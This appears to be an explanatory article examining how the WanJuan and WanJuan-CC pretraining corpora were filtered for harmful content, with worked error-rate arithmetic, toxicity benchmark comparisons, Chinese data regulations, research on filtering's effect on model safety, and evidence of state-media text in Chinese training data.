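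The method is fast enough to run on hundreds of millions of documents with ordinary processors. But it mostly ignores word order, although developers can add pairs of neighbouring words. It also can't easily distinguish a news report on a murder from a text that celebrates one. Chinese is harder to filter because a program has to split the text into words first, and because spammers often replace a sensitive character with another that sounds the same.

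### What the team looked for

Conghui He and colleagues trained separate Chinese and English FastText models to detect pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and "other toxic themes". "Attacks" probably means abuse aimed at people. Gambling is presumably listed because it is illegal in mainland China and betting sites spam the Chinese web.

The WanJuan team doesn't say who labelled the training examples for its filtering models, what cut-offs it used, how often the models were wrong or what share of documents it deleted. It is also unclear whether each category had its own model. If the "security upgrade" of October 2023 was another round of filtering, the August version still contained material that the team considered harmful.

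The team also claims "value alignment", by which they mean filtering out pornography, violence and bias, not training a model to behave in a certain way. Their list of classifiers doesn't include one for bias, and they don't explain how else they found it. Bias would be hard for FastText to detect, since a prejudiced sentence may contain only ordinary words.

The WanJuan paper also mentions manual verification but gives no sample size. People can't have read more than a tiny part of the corpus. At ten seconds per document, one person working full-time would need about 1.7 million hours, or 870 years, to check all 624 million documents.

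Conghui He and colleagues describe using safety classifiers only on web text. They describe no such step for the illustrated articles, more than half of which come from self-media and other non-official sources, and no check of the images. Even if they did check the images, a site can later replace the picture at the linked address.

### Political content

The filtering may have removed political material, but neither the paper nor SourcePulse's summary of the project's GitHub page mentions this. The team's list of removed content includes "other toxic themes" and "bias", which could include politics but are also common terms for insults and prejudice. SourcePulse describes a focus on "alignment with mainstream Chinese values" through algorithms and manual evaluation. In Chinese official language, mainstream values cover politics as well as public decency, so the phrase suggests a broader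 filter than the paper describes, though it is a second-hand paraphrase.

Chen, a management professor at Tongji University, argued in 2024 that Chinese corpora should reflect the values of socialist culture with Chinese characteristics. He is not a WanJuan author, so his article is evidence of prevailing opinion but not of what the filters did.

A fair test of whether the filtering removed politically sensitive material would compare WanJuan with unfiltered Chinese text from the same Common Crawl snapshots, but the paper doesn't identify them. Searching the released text for sensitive names and events would not be enough. Chinese websites already delete much of this material, so it could be rare in WanJuan even if the team removed none of it.

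### Chinese rules on training data

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, a day after WanJuan's reported release. They require providers to use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, and a published dataset is not in itself such a service.

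The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets more detailed safety requirements for these services. Its 2024 predecessor required developers to reject any data source with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful content.

A companion standard specifically covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft under the title *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. According to the translators, the draft treats criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China as safety problems. China finalised the standard in April 2025.

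He and colleagues mention none of these rules, and both standards are later than the corpus.

### How errors add up

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes on a corpus of this size. If 2 percent of a million documents were harmful, a filter that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly removed 1 percent of the rest would miss 2,000 harmful documents and remove 9,800 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
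|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 |
| Kept | 2,000 | 970,200 | 972,200 |

The filter cuts the harmful share from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, but 35 percent of what it removes is harmless. If 0.2 percent of WanJuan's 603 million web documents were also harmful, that would be about 1.2 million documents.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful text was before filtering. If only 0.2 percent of the documents were harmful, the same filter would remove 1,800 harmful documents and 9,980 harmless ones, so 85 percent of the deletions would be mistakes. A stricter cut-off catches more harmful text but also deletes more harmless text. Without error rates, nobody can tell how the WanJuan team balanced the two.

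The 90 percent catch rate in the example above may be too high. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces HarmFormer, a classifier that reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels it safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without being toxic, a distinction FastText handles poorly. HarmFormer's developers trained it on 253,000 labelled samples. On their own test set, it caught 81 percent of the toxic material, and 88 percent of what it flagged was toxic. At an 81 percent catch rate, 3,800 harmful documents would remain in the example, instead of 2,000.

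### WanJuan-CC, the better-documented successor

The same group gave a much fuller account of its safety filtering for WanJuan-CC. Jin and colleagues started with about 68 billion English documents from 90 Common Crawl snapshots. After rule-based filtering and deduplication, they applied four safety filters, each of which caught some material the others missed.

The WanJuan team first blocked about 13 million web domains and 36,289 words. They kept the word list conservative because a word such as "breast" appears in medical pages as well as pornographic ones (this example is not from the paper). They then used two BERT classifiers to find toxic and pornographic text that the lists had missed. For toxicity, they used labelled online comments from a public competition and treated a comment as toxic if it had any of six labels, including threat, insult and identity hate. For pornography, they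 took 100,000 pages from known pornographic sites and as many from elsewhere. They checked the labels with an outside service, which left 60,000 examples, and had people label the test set.

Finally, they masked personal data with regular expressions, search patterns for text in a fixed format. The patterns covered email and physical addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, locations, passports, identity cards and bank accounts. Conghui He and colleagues do not mention masking personal data in WanJuan 1.0.

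| Stage of WanJuan-CC | Share of remaining documents removed |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 37.8% |
| Deduplication | 90.2% |
| Safety filters | 14.3% |
| Quality classifiers | about 50% |

By these figures, the safety filters deleted roughly 590 million documents, almost as many as the text part of WanJuan 1.0 contains. The English web may have far more harmful text than the 2 percent in the example, or the filters may have deleted a lot of harmless pages. Jin and colleagues say they will report how well the two classifiers performed but give no accuracy figures. The toxicity classifier is the more doubtful of the two, since it was trained on short comments and then applied to whole web pages.

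The group tested the finished data by drawing 100,000 random documents each from WanJuan-CC and two other open web corpora, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, and scoring them with Perspective API, Google's service for rating abusive language. For each type of harm, they plotted the percentage of documents scoring above every possible cut-off and measured the area under the curve. This area equals the average score multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

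| Average Perspective score × 100 | RefinedWeb | RedPajama | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity overall | 4.48 | 4.02 | 3.45 |
| Swearing | 2.88 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Sexual content | 2.42 | 2.19 | 1.28 |
| Insults | 2.39 | 2.16 | 1.83 |
| Threats | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Attacks on identity | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

WanJuan-CC did best on every measure. Compared with RefinedWeb, its average is 47 percent lower for sexual content but only 14 percent lower for threats. Averages are a crude measure here, because most web pages score close to zero and the few very bad ones hardly affect the result. The test also somewhat favours WanJuan-CC, because the group trained its toxicity classifier on comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. The filter and the test therefore probably miss some of the same toxic text.

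Jin and colleagues then trained models on WanJuan-CC and RefinedWeb. At 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the WanJuan-CC model predicted held-out text slightly better on all four test sets. At 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it scored higher on four of six benchmarks and averaged 61.4 percent, against 60.3 for the RefinedWeb model. Its largest loss was 2.6 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These benchmarks measure ability, and the group didn't test whether either model produced less abuse. The two corpora also differ in every cleaning step, so the results don't isolate the effect of the safety filters.

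Each released document comes with its toxicity and pornography scores, a practical improvement that lets developers apply a stricter filter without training a classifier. The sample record on OpenDataLab's project page, a blog post about moving house, scores 0.002 and 0.003. The release doesn't include the deleted documents, though, so outsiders can look for harmful pages that the filters missed but not for harmless ones that they removed.

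### Does filtering make models safer?

In the most thorough recent experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. Most of the text came from DCLM, an open web corpus. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4 percent of the main training documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also tried a milder version, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents. It cleared nearly half of them, which suggests that a word list alone can delete a lot of harmless text.

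The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about such weapons, and no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On other subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered one. The filtering also withstood deliberate tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over 10,000 steps, and the models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

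This matters for openly released models, which users can retrain. But when the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, fixed that problem when the model had not been retrained, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

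Little of this benefit would carry over to WanJuan. Its named filter categories include pornography, gambling and insults, but none covers biology or weapons, so its filters would probably keep a scientific paper on making a virus more infectious.

Filtering out toxic text can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other 2025 research projects in which it sometimes left models less robust. A likely reason is that a model trained on little abusive text learns less about recognising abuse, which gives its developers less to build on when they later train it to refuse. Filtering out knowledge is different, because a model can learn to be rude from a few examples in a prompt but can't easily work out a laboratory procedure it has never encountered.

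*Safety Pretraining* (2025) offers an alternative to deletion. It scored text for harm, then had a model rewrite harmful passages to explain why they are harmful while keeping their historical and scientific facts. Timing also seems to matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested adding safety-oriented data at different points in training, and models benefited in ordinary use when it was added at the start or a fifth of the way through. If that holds generally, cleaning a pretraining corpus is worthwhile even for developers who plan safety training later, but it should involve more than deletion.

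WanJuan's short account of its safety filtering was normal for the industry, and developers still disclose little about theirs. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* mentioned filtering out sexual content and personal data but described detection of individual harms as a future step.

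### State media in Chinese training text

Text that isn't toxic can still shape a model's politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. They compared the corpus's documents with about 531,000 newspaper articles published on government instructions and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They counted two documents as a match if they shared many five-word sequences.

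About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. The share was much higher for documents on political subjects, and reached 24 percent for those that mention plenary meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of this text.

This explains why a count by domain gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state outlets' own sites supply 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another open web corpus. Twelve percent of 1.64 percent is also about 0.2 percent, although the two teams used different corpora and lists of sites.

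To test whether such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, additional pretraining on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited "people's democracy". Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so a model trained on a large and varied Chinese corpus might shift less.

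None of these experiments or audits tested WanJuan. At the CulturaX rate, about 3.6 million of its 220 million Chinese web documents would match state articles. The number for the whole corpus could well be higher, because the team also added Chinese news, articles from authoritative media and video from state broadcasters. A filter for pornography, violence and abuse would leave nearly all of this material, because official news is polite and well edited. Researchers could run the matching method on WanJuan's public files, since it needs only the text and a collection of state articles.
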